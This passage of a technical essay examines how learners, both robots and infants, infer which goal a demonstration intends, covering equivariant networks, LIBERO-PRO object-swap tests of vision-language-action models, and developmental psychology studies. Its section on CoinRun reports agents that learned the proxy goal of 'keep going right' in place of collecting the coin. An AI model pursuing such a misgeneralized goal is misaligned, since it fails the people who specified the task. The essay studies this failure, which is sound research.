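A network that is equivariant only under rotations can still choose the block on the left if its input includes the direction the robot faces. Rotating the scene also rotates the robot, so the same block stays on its left, whereas a reflection swaps left and right. But if a gripper hangs midway between two identical blocks and the network's input lists only positions, a half turn about the gripper leaves the input unchanged while reversing any horizontal movement a. An equivariant network must then output a movement with a = −a, so the movement must be zero. Tangri and colleagues' robot avoids this problem because its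 input includes the goal. If the goal is one of the two blocks, the half turn makes the other block the goal, which changes the input.

The general remedy is to add an input that the transformation does change, which is called symmetry breaking. For the two blocks, it could be an arrow b that points left or right. The reflection exchanges the two arrows, so a rule f with

f(hx, hb) = hf(x, b)

can return the left block for the left arrow and the right block for the right arrow, and it is still equivariant. Xie and Smidt construct sets of such inputs for any group of transformations and draw one at random.

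A random draw is fine if the user says "hand me a block", since either will do. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, where the laws are symmetric and the outcomes are equally good, but only one can happen. If the user wants the left block, the goal rule is asymmetric, and a random arrow will be wrong half the time. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), a survey, makes a similar distinction between problems where the input lacks some information and problems where all the answers are equally valid.

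A single demonstration doesn't show which of these problems the robot has. Someone who takes the left of two identical blocks may have wanted that one, or may have been content with either and picked at random. Her choice rules out an equivariant goal only if she didn't pick at random.

Diffusion policies for robots already make random choices, because they start from random numbers and turn them into an action by removing noise step by step. In *MirrorDuo*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made each of these steps equivariant under reflection and trained the policy on demonstrations from one side of a workspace. On one task, it succeeded 92% of the time on that side and never on the other. They attribute the failure to the fresh noise at each step, which breaks the symmetry of any single run. This explanation seems incomplete. The noise is equally likely to push either way, so the policy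 should do equally well on both sides on average. A more likely cause is that the pictures weren't exact mirror images. The robot's wrist, for instance, is always on its right. When the team added mirrored copies of the demonstrations, success on the other side rose to 54%.

### Imposing a symmetry that the task lacks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three situations. Take a network that is equivariant under h, and a setting x that occurs in its task. The equivariance is

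- *correct* if hx also occurs and its right answer is the transformed answer for x
- *incorrect* if hx also occurs and its right answer is something else
- *extrinsic* if hx never occurs

One of their experiments mixes two robot tasks. In the stacking task, the robot puts a green triangle on a blue cube, and the mirror image of a correct solution is also correct. In the sorting task, it pushes a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, and the mirror image of a correct solution is wrong. A network that is equivariant under reflection must do mirrored things in mirrored scenes, so it can sort correctly in at most one scene of each mirrored pair. If a share c of the tasks are stacking tasks, its success rate is at most

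c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.5 + 0.5c

The measured success rates stayed close to this limit, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mixture.

Invariance to rotation also makes printed sixes and nines harder to distinguish. A network that gave the same answer when a picture was rotated or mirrored recognised 63% of sixes and 76% of nines, compared with 95% and 96% for an ordinary network. Its average accuracy on the two digits could not exceed 50% if a six were always an upside-down nine, but in some fonts they differ slightly.

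Extrinsic equivariance can help or hurt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the three categories, concludes that extrinsic equivariance may aid learning, whereas incorrect equivariance is necessarily harmful. Experiments by Tangri and colleagues support the claim that extrinsic equivariance can help. Their camera was slightly slanted, so rotating its picture didn't give the picture of a rotated scene, but the equivariant network still did better than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues found a case where extrinsic equivariance hurts by colouring the two sides of the workspace different shades of grey, so that no scene's mirror image ever occurred. The reflection-equivariant network had to learn the shades to tell the sides apart, and it sorted correctly only 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary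 network.

When a goal is given by example, extrinsic equivariance can also determine how the robot interprets it without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, a user recorded demonstrations in a thousand rooms, always with the red block on the left. If no room is the mirror image of another, a reflection-equivariant network can fit all the demonstrations perfectly. It must then reach for the red block on the right in the mirror image of any of these rooms. Because of its architecture, the network follows the goal "whatever is red", although the demonstrations fit "the block on my left" equally well. Wang and colleagues' theory assumes that the robot encounters the same mixture of scenes in use as in training. Once it encounters mirrored rooms, the equivariance is no longer extrinsic, and whether it is correct depends on what the user meant.

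Getting the symmetry of the world wrong has a different cost, since the robot may have the right target but fail to reach it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, study this in grids with obstacles that the agent's description of its state leaves out. The agent treats rotated positions as equivalent, but the obstacles don't rotate. They prove that if the assumed symmetry causes an error of at most δ in any single step, the error in the estimated values is at most

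δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the estimates can be off by up to 100 times δ, even in places with no obstacle nearby. In the experiments, the strictly equivariant agent got worse fastest as obstacles were added. On a simulated arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, strictly equivariant training became unstable or collapsed.

Their solution is to train two predictors of what each action will do, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where the two predictions differ greatly, the agent switches to networks without the symmetry. This kept the advantages of equivariance on open ground and performed best in the grids at every number of obstacles. The switch can also respond to asymmetric rewards, for instance when the agent can pass through some obstacles for a penalty. But the agent learns about these asymmetries from the rewards it receives. A robot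 that has seen one example in another scene has no rewards that depend on what the user wanted, so it has no data that would make the two predictions differ.

Even the world's symmetries are hard to guess correctly. *MIRROR* (2026) compares several sources of symmetries for robots that imitate demonstrations. Without symmetries, the average success rate was 80.5%. Hand-designed symmetries lowered it, while symmetries that the paper's new method discovered in recordings of robots raised it to 85.1%.

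### Moral consistency as equivariance

*Alignment from equivariance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests applying these ideas to ethics and proposes that moral and legal consistency, once made precise, "simply are equivariance".

The post discusses embezzlement. Suppose someone tells a language model that Ahmed has embezzled money and asks what to do, and let h replace Ahmed's name with Colin's. If the model answers "report Ahmed to the police", equivariance requires it to answer "report Colin to the police" when the name is changed. If it answers "report this person to the police", the answer should be invariant. Building the property into the network would guarantee this behaviour, which ordinary training doesn't. The network might also learn from fewer corrections, since a correction about Ahmed would apply to Colin too. The post cites a tenfold reduction in training data in computer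 vision, but its author doesn't know how to build a network that is equivariant to a moral principle.

The more basic difficulty is that someone must first decide which differences between cases matter. In one of the post's examples, a network that ignores scale may confuse a real truck with a toy one on a lawn. In another, a name shouldn't matter to a charge of embezzlement, but the author thinks it might matter to which questions one should ask after an assault, perhaps because it can point to a motive. Two judges can disagree about whether a defendant's youth should reduce the sentence and both be consistent. They differ on which transformations should leave the sentence unchanged, and we can't use equivariance to decide who is right.

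Consistency also doesn't determine the answers once the list of differences to ignore is fixed. A model that recommends calling the police about everybody is invariant under every change of name. A commenter on the post points out that equivariance built into a network's architecture also holds for inputs unlike any in its training. That is reassuring if the list is right, but if the list includes a difference that matters, the model will ignore it everywhere.

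The proof about identical blocks applies here too. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last cup of coffee, and their claims differ only in their names. Swapping the names leaves the case unchanged, so an equivariant rule cannot give the cup to either of them. It can split the coffee or toss a coin.

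## Which reading do trained systems adopt?

Most learning systems have no built-in symmetry that determines which reading they adopt. Researchers find out which reading a system learned in training by changing the setting and seeing where the system goes.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching the obstacles in between. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many different levels as it needs.

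In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, picking up many coins by accident on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at staying alive.

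In the training levels, "get the coin", "go to the wall at the end" and "keep going right" all lead to the same spot. To tell the last two goals apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

The agent's critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. So the part of the system that chose the actions had learned "keep going right" and the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall", but neither had learned to value the coin.

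Varied training levels can prevent this, but only if the coin's position varies too. The agents had trained on a huge variety of levels, all with the coin at the end. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent learned to find coins in every part of the level.

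Other games need more variation. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a larger and larger area around the corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. The mazes Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied also differed in how many separating levels training needed, so no single amount of variation seems to be enough everywhere.

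Even when position can't be the goal, an agent may have to choose between two absolute readings. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour. Brown and Young's agents also looked for coloured shapes in mazes, but shape generally mattered more than colour in their choices. An agent's first training goal also still influenced its choices after it was trained on a different goal. Two agents that do equally well on their latest task may therefore read it differently because of their earlier training.

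### Robots that know one layout

Vision-language-action models usually learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. Developers typically start with a network trained on pictures and text, then train it further to reproduce a demonstrator's movements, given the scene and the instruction.

A common test for these models is LIBERO, whose 130 tasks include putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that each task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout. "Take the salad dressing" and "take whatever is in that place" therefore both fit all 50. The standard test doesn't separate these readings either, because it repeats the training tasks with only tiny shifts in the objects' positions.

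*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of the test with larger changes. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard test almost never succeeded when the objects were moved. On one group of tasks with moved objects, two widely used models, OpenVLA and π₀, never succeeded, while π₀.₅, the successor to π₀, succeeded 38% of the time.

The failed attempts were often smooth. In one test, the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, and the robot picked up the soup. When they left the spot empty, the robot still reached there and closed its gripper. It also made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

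An average score can hide such failures because most models perform well with repainted objects and reworded instructions, for which the old movement still works. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to the benchmark, tested OpenVLA-OFT under each of 22 changes to the scene or instruction. On one group of tasks, the model's success rate ranged from 0% to 93.3%, depending on the change.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the goal but kept the layout the same. In a scene where the robot had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, they asked for the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to keep picking up the original object. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as it had with the original instructions on tasks where the robot puts a grocery item into a basket. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models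 rely on fixed links between what they see and what they do, and tend to ignore the instruction.

The lowest published scores for changed goals exaggerate the problem, because they depend on which instruction the test software gave the model. Singh and Kanjilal report that π₀.₅ averaged 1% on the changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO's public ranking but 26% in an independent test that used the instruction from the changed task's own file. This doesn't affect the results for moved objects, since the instruction stays the same.

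### Where the gripper closes

A failed attempt doesn't show which goal a robot was pursuing. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded where the gripper first closed. They tested six models on five LIBERO tasks, each of which asks for one grocery item, and counted an attempt as a *reach* if the gripper first closed on that item.

One test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the models almost always moved the gripper to the requested object's old position and closed it on whatever was there. π₀.₅ usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

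This test can't show whether the scene or the instruction had sent the robot to the old place. A robot that ignores the instruction and does the scene's usual task goes there, and so does a robot that has learned "salad dressing means that spot". The second test separates them by keeping the scene and asking for a different object in it. Suppose that every demonstration in a scene was about the soup, and the researchers now ask for the butter. There are three places the robot might go:

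- where the soup is, if it follows the scene
- where the butter was in the butter's own demonstrations, if it has linked the word to a place
- where the butter is now, if it looks for the butter

The table shows how often each model's gripper closed at the places that matter:

| Model | Episodes in each test | Object moved: closed on the object | Object moved: closed at its old place | New request: closed where the scene's usual target was | New request: closed at the requested object's old place |
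|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 200 | 167 | 30 |
| π₀-FAST | 200 | 0 | 199 | 3 | 191 |
| π₀ | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 |
| π₀.₅ | 200 | 42 | 121 | 36 | 157 |

The first three models mostly did the scene's usual task whatever the instruction, so the conclusion of Fei and colleagues holds for them. The other three responded to the instruction but went to where the requested object used to be. Even π₀.₅ closed on the newly requested object only twice in 200 episodes.

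Both errors make the robot fail, so the success rate doesn't show which one occurred. They also need different fixes. A clearer instruction about what to fetch is unlikely to help OpenVLA-OFT if it hardly uses the instruction, whereas π₀ uses the instruction but connects it to the wrong thing.

### Two routes through one network

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the models could still locate the moved object. A model of this kind divides its pictures into patches and its instruction into words or parts of words. Each piece is a *token*, and *attention* measures how much one token draws on another. The researchers measured the attention from the tokens for an object's name to each part of the picture.

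In π₀.₅, attention from an object's name followed the object when it was moved. Averaged over nine moved objects, the name attended to the object's patches 6.4 times as much as to an average patch, compared with 0.8 times in π₀ and 1.2 times in π₀-FAST. All three models were built on the vision-language model PaliGemma, in which the attention does follow the object. π₀ and π₀-FAST lost this behavior during training on robot data, before they were trained on LIBERO.

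So π₀.₅ usually went to the old place even though its attention had located the object. Attending to the object doesn't show that the model uses its location to choose movements, so the researchers tested this by blocking connections inside the network. The instruction can affect the robot's movements by two routes. In one, the picture tokens attend to the instruction and the movement tokens then attend to the picture tokens. In the other, the movement tokens attend to the instruction directly.

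They also adopted a stricter count. In two of the five tasks, the swap had put the requested object in a place where the robot had learned to pick up other things, so closing there might have been habit. Leaving out such cases reduced the unmodified model's reaches from 42 to 29. The table gives π₀.₅'s results after the objects moved, in 200 episodes for each row:

| Connections blocked | Reaches, stricter count | Closed at the old place | Completed the task |
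|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Route through the picture | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

π₀.₅ never reached the moved object without the route through the picture, so it had been using what it saw. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of reaches, so that route had been steering the arm towards the object's old position. A repeat with 250 episodes gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches for the unmodified model, 0 without the route through the picture and 71 without the direct route.

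In the original scenes, π₀.₅ reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot there, so training does little to favor one over the other. After the objects moved, and with its direct route blocked, π₀ still closed at the object's old position in 198 of 200 episodes, which fits the finding that its attention doesn't follow the object.

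A further experiment shows more directly that the instruction alone can send the arm to a particular place. The researchers let π₀.₅'s movement tokens read an instruction for a second object while the picture tokens still read the original request for orange juice. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed where the second object had been in the demonstrations for that object. This never happened when the movement tokens read the original instruction or no instruction.

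Zhang and colleagues turned these findings into a correction that needs no retraining. Like a diffusion policy, π₀.₅ turns random numbers into a movement step by step. At each step, the network predicts an adjustment v. One can measure the effect of a route by comparing v with the adjustment the network predicts when that route is blocked:

v_g = v − v(without the route through the picture)

v_d = v − v(without the direct route)

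For the first of these, the correction blocks only the main camera's picture from reading the names of objects. It then replaces v with

v + a·v_g − b·v_d

with a = 5 and b = 1, which strengthens the effect of the picture and removes the direct effect of the instruction.

In a one-dimensional example, positive numbers move the hand towards the object and negative numbers move it towards the old place. Suppose v is −2. Without the route through the picture it would be −3, and without the direct route it would be 1. Then v_g is 1 and v_d is −3. The corrected adjustment is −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, so the hand now moves towards the object.

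On ten LIBERO tasks with swapped objects, the unmodified model reached the requested object in 22.0% of episodes and completed the task in 16.6%. With the correction, it reached the object in 52.6% and completed the task in 40.8%. Both reach rates include reaches that the stricter count leaves out. For a milk carton, reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose a and b partly on these same tasks, but the reach rate also rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those used to choose them.

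The correction didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name didn't draw the model's attention to the right bottle. Strengthening the whole instruction could make things worse, because it also strengthens the link between an object's name and its old location. One method that strengthens the whole instruction cut the number of reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50.

The correction gives the model no new information, so π₀.₅ must already have been able to pursue many objects at their new positions. When it goes to the old place, it has two conflicting tendencies, and the one toward that place is usually stronger.

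### A goal or a movement?

It is tempting to say that π₀ has adopted the reading "that place in the room". But perhaps it has no goal of that kind and just repeats a movement that used to work. Zhou and colleagues favour this explanation and attribute the results to rote memorisation of movements and layouts. The two accounts predict different things when something other than the target's position changes:

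| Change | Place-based goal | Replayed movement |
|---|---|---|
| The arm starts from a different position | It still arrives at the usual place | It ends up off target |
| The usual place is empty | It has nothing to pick up there and may stop | It closes on air |
| The object is heavier | It may adjust its grip and lift | It lifts as before |
| The object at the usual place is a few centimetres off | It goes to the exact usual spot and misses | It does the same |

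Several results look like replay. In tests by Fei and colleagues, changing the arm's starting pose reduced π₀'s success rate from 94.2% to 6.6% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 37.2%. But an unfamiliar pose could also disrupt a robot that was trying to reach the right place, and the success rates don't show where the arms ended up. Closing the gripper on air also fits replay, but a robot with a place-based goal might do the same if it never checked whether anything was there.

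In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) tested six models on objects such as mugs and pots. The simulator made the objects heavier, as if filled, and either the instruction or the picture indicated the change. Most models lifted the heavier objects much as before, and success rates fell. Three did change their movements, but in response to the new words or pixels, and none of the three lifted heavy objects more slowly, as people do. This suggests that the lifting is largely habitual. It is weaker evidence about the goal, since a robot can head for the right object without representing its weight.

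The last row of the table is a problem for both accounts. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object by 10 cm, and π₀.₅ followed it. They then swapped two objects and also shifted them. In all nine of these trials, the robot went for the wrong object, the one now near the requested object's old place, but it adjusted its movement to that object's new position. A robot that replayed a fixed movement couldn't do this, and neither could one whose goal was an exact point in the room.

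Chen and colleagues propose that the instruction selects a familiar behaviour and that vision then adapts it to the scene. They watched 381 attempts by π₀.₅ after various changes to the scene or instruction. In 69%, the robot did the scene's original task, another learned task, or a mixture. In 27%, it did what the change required, at least approximately, and in 4% its behaviour became incoherent.

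How far an object has moved matters in the way one would expect if vision only makes local adjustments. Zhang and colleagues moved objects to new positions and left the old places empty. The table shows how often each model reached them:

| Model | Less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π₀-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π₀.₅ | 100% | 55% | 24% |

Even π₀, whose attention doesn't find moved objects by name, could reach some that were still near their old positions. The robot's wrist camera may have the object in view once the hand is close to the old position.

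Chen and colleagues also intervened inside π₀.₅. While it worked on one task, they kept replacing the internal state that its movements depend on with the state from the beginning of another task. In 109 of 200 episodes, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object, which never happened without the replacement. This shows that the internal state strongly affects where the arm goes, but it could represent either a destination or a stored movement. The robot never completed the other task, but this isn't evidence against a destination, because the replacement also kept the model from seeing the current scene.

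The case that the agent has a goal is stronger for CoinRun. Each level has different obstacles, so no fixed series of jumps would get an agent through all of them. Langosco and colleagues also devised a formal test, which compares the probability of an agent's path if it is heading for some square of a grid with the path's probability under a model that assumes no goal. They tried it on two kinds of failure. One agent reliably went to the goal's old square from any starting point, and the test gave a probability above 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere, and its probability was about 7%.

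A similar test on robots would start the arm from several familiar positions and record where the gripper closes. Until then, π₀ and π₀.₅ are probably best described as a mixture, in which the instruction sends the arm to a familiar area and vision guides it to something there. With π₀.₅, the arm also tends to move toward the requested object, so no single reading from the two-block scene describes it well.

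The swaps in LIBERO-PRO move objects but leave the base of the robot's arm where it was, so "that place in the room" and "that place relative to me" pick out the same point before and after the swap. Even if a model has a place-based goal, these tests don't show whether that goal is absolute or indexical. Distinguishing the two would require moving the robot.

### Newer models

Some newer systems do much better when objects move. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model that reasons before it acts, trained only on LIBERO, succeeded in 57.5% of the LIBERO-PRO tests with swapped objects, compared with 20.8% for π₀.₅. It scored 57.4% on changed tasks. The paper compares this with 0.75% for π₀.₅, but that figure comes from the original LIBERO-PRO results, and the 26% from the independent test is probably a fairer comparison. The new model did worse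 than π₀.₅ on tests in which the old behaviour still works. It scored 60.2%, compared with 96.0% for π₀.₅, when objects looked different, and 73.3%, compared with 95.8%, when the instruction was reworded.

*HarnessPAI* (2026), which describes a software harness for controlling robots, reports 493 successes in 500 attempts with swapped groceries and 496 in 500 with changed tasks. Singh and Kanjilal found that retraining on varied layouts also helps, as did Chen and colleagues.

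However, recent models can still fail when the setting or task changes. The model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) succeeded 98.4% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks, but only 8.8% of the time when objects were moved and 5.0% when the task changed.

*ManipScope* provides the most direct comparison. It tests robot policies on a different simulator, starting the robot in exactly the same scene several times and asking for a different object each time. A robot with a fixed preference would never follow all the instructions. A robot that picked at random would follow both instructions a quarter of the time in scenes with two objects, and all three instructions once in 27 times in scenes with three. Over the benchmark's mix of scenes, picking at random gives a score of 16%.

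Ten policies together managed 3.9%, well below that, partly because of their training data. Each training task with blocks had one fixed goal, and its instructions differed only in wording, so a policy never needed to use the instruction to choose between objects. Some models also predict a video of what they are about to do, but the video isn't a reliable check, because it can match the movement even when both involve the wrong object.

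An agent based on GPT-6, which controlled the robot through software tools, followed every instruction in 88% of the scenes, so the requests were clear enough to follow. Two of the policies followed instructions about colour, although others trained on the same data did not. Different models can therefore adopt different readings of the same ambiguous training data.

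## Which reading do people and animals adopt?

A person who shows a robot a task has one reading in mind and may not notice the others. A robot that favours the same reading will guess her goal correctly more often, even before it has seen an example that separates the readings. It therefore helps to know which reading people favour. Psychologists have studied this in infants, adults and rats, mostly for other reasons but with much the same method as the robot tests.

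### The ball and the bear

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward published an experiment with infants, who tend to look longer at things that surprise them. The infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right, until they began to lose interest. The experimenters then swapped the toys' positions. In the trials that followed, the hand sometimes reached to the same side as before, for the other toy, and sometimes to the new side, for the original toy.

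Woo (2023) recounts in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that 6- and 9-month-olds looked longer when the hand went to the old place for a different toy, seemingly because they expected it to follow the original toy. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, put the infants' success at about 75%. Woodward found a similar but weaker pattern at 5 months. The pattern disappeared when an inanimate, arm-sized object touched the toy instead of a hand, so infants don't expect every moving object to follow a toy.

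As with the two blocks, the swap can't distinguish between some readings. "That very ball" and "any ball" predict the same reach. So do "that place in the room" and "the place on the person's left", because the person never moves.

Younger infants don't seem to have this default. In *Open-Minded, Not Naïve*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2021) showed 20 three-month-olds a person who kept reaching for the same toy in the same place. After the two toys swapped places, the infants looked for 21.5 seconds on average when she reached for the other toy and 21.3 seconds when she reached for the original one. In a second experiment, 24 infants watched an actor always take the same toy while the two toys kept trading places. The original toy then appeared in a third place, where he had never reached. The infants looked for 13.2 seconds when he took the other toy and 9.5 seconds when he took the original.

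The reaches in the second experiment were separating examples, and the infants apparently learned from them. Before that, they behaved like a learner that considers both readings possible. But Woo and colleagues hadn't yet tested the opposite case, an actor who always reaches to one place whatever is there. If three-month-olds learned that goal more slowly, they would already favour the reading in which the goal is the object. The two experiments also differed in setting, with one in a laboratory and the other over video calls.

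The researchers suggest that infants may acquire the default by watching people. In industrialised societies, most objects have the same uses wherever they are, so what an object is usually matters more than where it is. For people who forage, where a plant grows can matter more. Location can also matter in an ordinary kitchen, where someone clearing the table takes whatever is on it and a guest eats with the fork next to her own plate.

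### The same test for machines

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned this experiment and several others into a test for machines. Its short animations show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. In its version of Woodward's test, one shape, the agent, can move to either of two objects, and it moves to the same one eight times while both stay in roughly the same places. The objects then trade places, and the animation ends with the agent going either to the object it went to before or to the place it went to before.

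The tested neural networks predicted either the agent's next movement or the next picture. Gandhi and colleagues measured each network's largest prediction error during each ending. A network passed an episode if this error was smaller in the ending where the agent followed the object, so guessing would score 50%.

One network scored 26.3%, so in almost three quarters of the episodes its predictions fitted a return to the old place better. The other two scored 48.3% and 47.6%. They mostly predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer, regardless of what it had done before.

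This happened even though the training data contained 10,000 episodes in which an agent kept choosing the same object while the objects' places varied. In those episodes, both objects were right next to the agent. The networks learned to predict its choices there, but didn't apply what they had learned when the agent had to cross the grid. So examples that distinguish the two readings in one kind of scene may not be enough to teach a network the same reading in another.

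Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, then showed the animations to 11-month-olds. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object, in experiments with 24 and 48 infants. The evidence is modest, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.049, but it agrees with the earlier work on hands. On the same animations, one of three networks predicted that the agent would return to the old place, and the other two made no clear prediction either way.

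The infants did not do well on another task, in which the agent kept choosing one object and then the obstacles on the grid changed. When the agent switched objects, the infants looked about equally long whether or not it could still reach its usual one. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the new layout may have looked like a different place, to which infants didn't carry over the agent's goal. If so, an infant may know what somebody wants in one setting but not apply that knowledge in another, as a goal given by example requires them to do.

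Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model that scored 99.7% on the swapped objects. It assumes that each agent chooses a goal object with some fixed probabilities, which the model estimates from the agent's earlier choices. For example, suppose the model starts as if it had already seen the agent choose each of two objects once. After eight choices of the same object, the probability that the agent chooses it again is

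(1 + 8) / (2 + 8) = 0.9

The swap doesn't affect this number, because the model counts objects, not places. Its score therefore shows how well a program that already has the right reading can solve the benchmark, but not how a program could find that reading. If an agent always went to one corner and took whatever was there, the model could only represent this as a changing preference among objects.

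Treger and Ullman gave a similar test to 200 adults and eight vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and video. In half of the videos, a person or an animal moved to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushed something inanimate, such as a ball, towards one of them. The objects then traded places, and the adults and models chose between two pictures of what would happen next. The table shows how often the adults and four of the newer models chose the picture with the same object:

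| | Person or animal | Thing pushed by a pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% |

Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't differ significantly from the adults in either column. GPT-5.2 often predicted that even a pushed ball would follow the object, while Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted that even a person would return to the old place. The other four models chose the same object between 35% and 53% of the time, whatever was moving. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the results show that models of about the same age can have opposite defaults.

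A quarter of the adults expected the person or animal to return to the old place. Suppose that demonstrators mean the object as often as these observers assumed it, in 75% of cases. A robot that always assumes the object is then right 75% of the time. A robot that copies the spread of human answers, and assumes the object in a random 75% of cases, is right only

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

or 62.5% of the time. To make the best use of a human default, a robot should adopt the most common answer unless it has evidence against it.

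### "Make it the same"

If a goal depends on position, people also have to choose a frame of reference. Stephen Levinson and his colleagues tested this choice with a task that Li and Gleitman (2002) describe in *Turning the tables*. A person memorises a row of three toy animals on a table. She then turns round to face a second table, where the experimenter hands her the animals and asks her to set them up the same way as before.

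Suppose she faced west at first and the animals' noses pointed north, to her right. At the second table she faces east, and she can correctly point the noses either north, which is now to her left, or to her right, which is now south.

Dutch speakers overwhelmingly preserved left and right, while most speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, preserved the compass direction. The Tzeltal speakers live on a hillside in Tenejapa, Mexico. Even on flat ground, they often describe objects as "uphill" or "downhill" of each other when English speakers would say "left" or "right". Levinson and his colleagues concluded that the language people speak affects how they reason about space.

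Li and Gleitman objected that the surroundings had differed too. The Dutch had done the task in a laboratory room, but the Tenejapans had done it outdoors, near a large house that could serve as a landmark. So Li and Gleitman repeated the task with American students, who all spoke English:

- With the blinds down, nearly all of the ten students preserved left and right.
- With the blinds up and a library in view, about half of another ten preserved the compass direction.
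- Outdoors, the 20 students also split about evenly.

The landmarks also made students notice the ambiguity. Only 20% asked what "the same" meant when the blinds were down, compared with 70% in the other two conditions. The experimenter just told them to make it the same.

In a further experiment, a pair of toy ducks stood at the south end of the first table, to the student's right. For 20 students, an identical pair stood on the right of the second table, and these students mostly preserved left and right. For another 20, the identical pair stood at the south end of the second table, and these students mostly preserved the compass direction. Li and Gleitman concluded that landmarks could produce both the Dutch and the Tenejapan patterns without any difference in language.

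Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) reply in *Returning the tables* that Li and Gleitman overlooked a distinction between frames of reference and therefore misinterpreted their own results. For example, a student who remembers that the noses pointed towards the ducks can follow that rule at either second table. The rule gives the left-right answer when the ducks are on her right and the compass answer when they are at the south end. Both groups may therefore have used the same frame, centred on the ducks, without thinking about left or south. One could separate the three readings by putting the ducks at the far edge of the second table, so that "towards the ducks", "to my right" and "south" all point in different directions.

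This objection is weaker for the students who could see the library, since about half of them changed their answer without any ducks. But they may have used the library as a landmark instead of following the compass direction, and both would lead to the same answer because the library stays where it is.

Later work supports the link with language, though not necessarily its direction. In *Plasticity of human spatial memory*, Haun, Rapold and colleagues (2011) compared Dutch and Namibian schoolchildren in four experiments and found that the children's performance correlated with the dominant frame of reference in their language. FORRT's replication database lists a successful replication from 2018 in its entry *Plasticity of human spatial cognition*. Speakers of different languages also tend to differ in schooling, surroundings and way of life, so a correlation can't show whether language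 or one of these other differences is responsible.

Li and Gleitman explain the difference another way. "Make it the same" is ambiguous, so people guess what the speaker probably means, partly from how their community usually talks about space. That makes their task very similar to the robot's. Two communities give opposite answers to the same request, and raising the blinds can change an individual's answer. For the robot's purposes, these findings matter more than whether language shapes thought.

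### Turn right, or go to that place?

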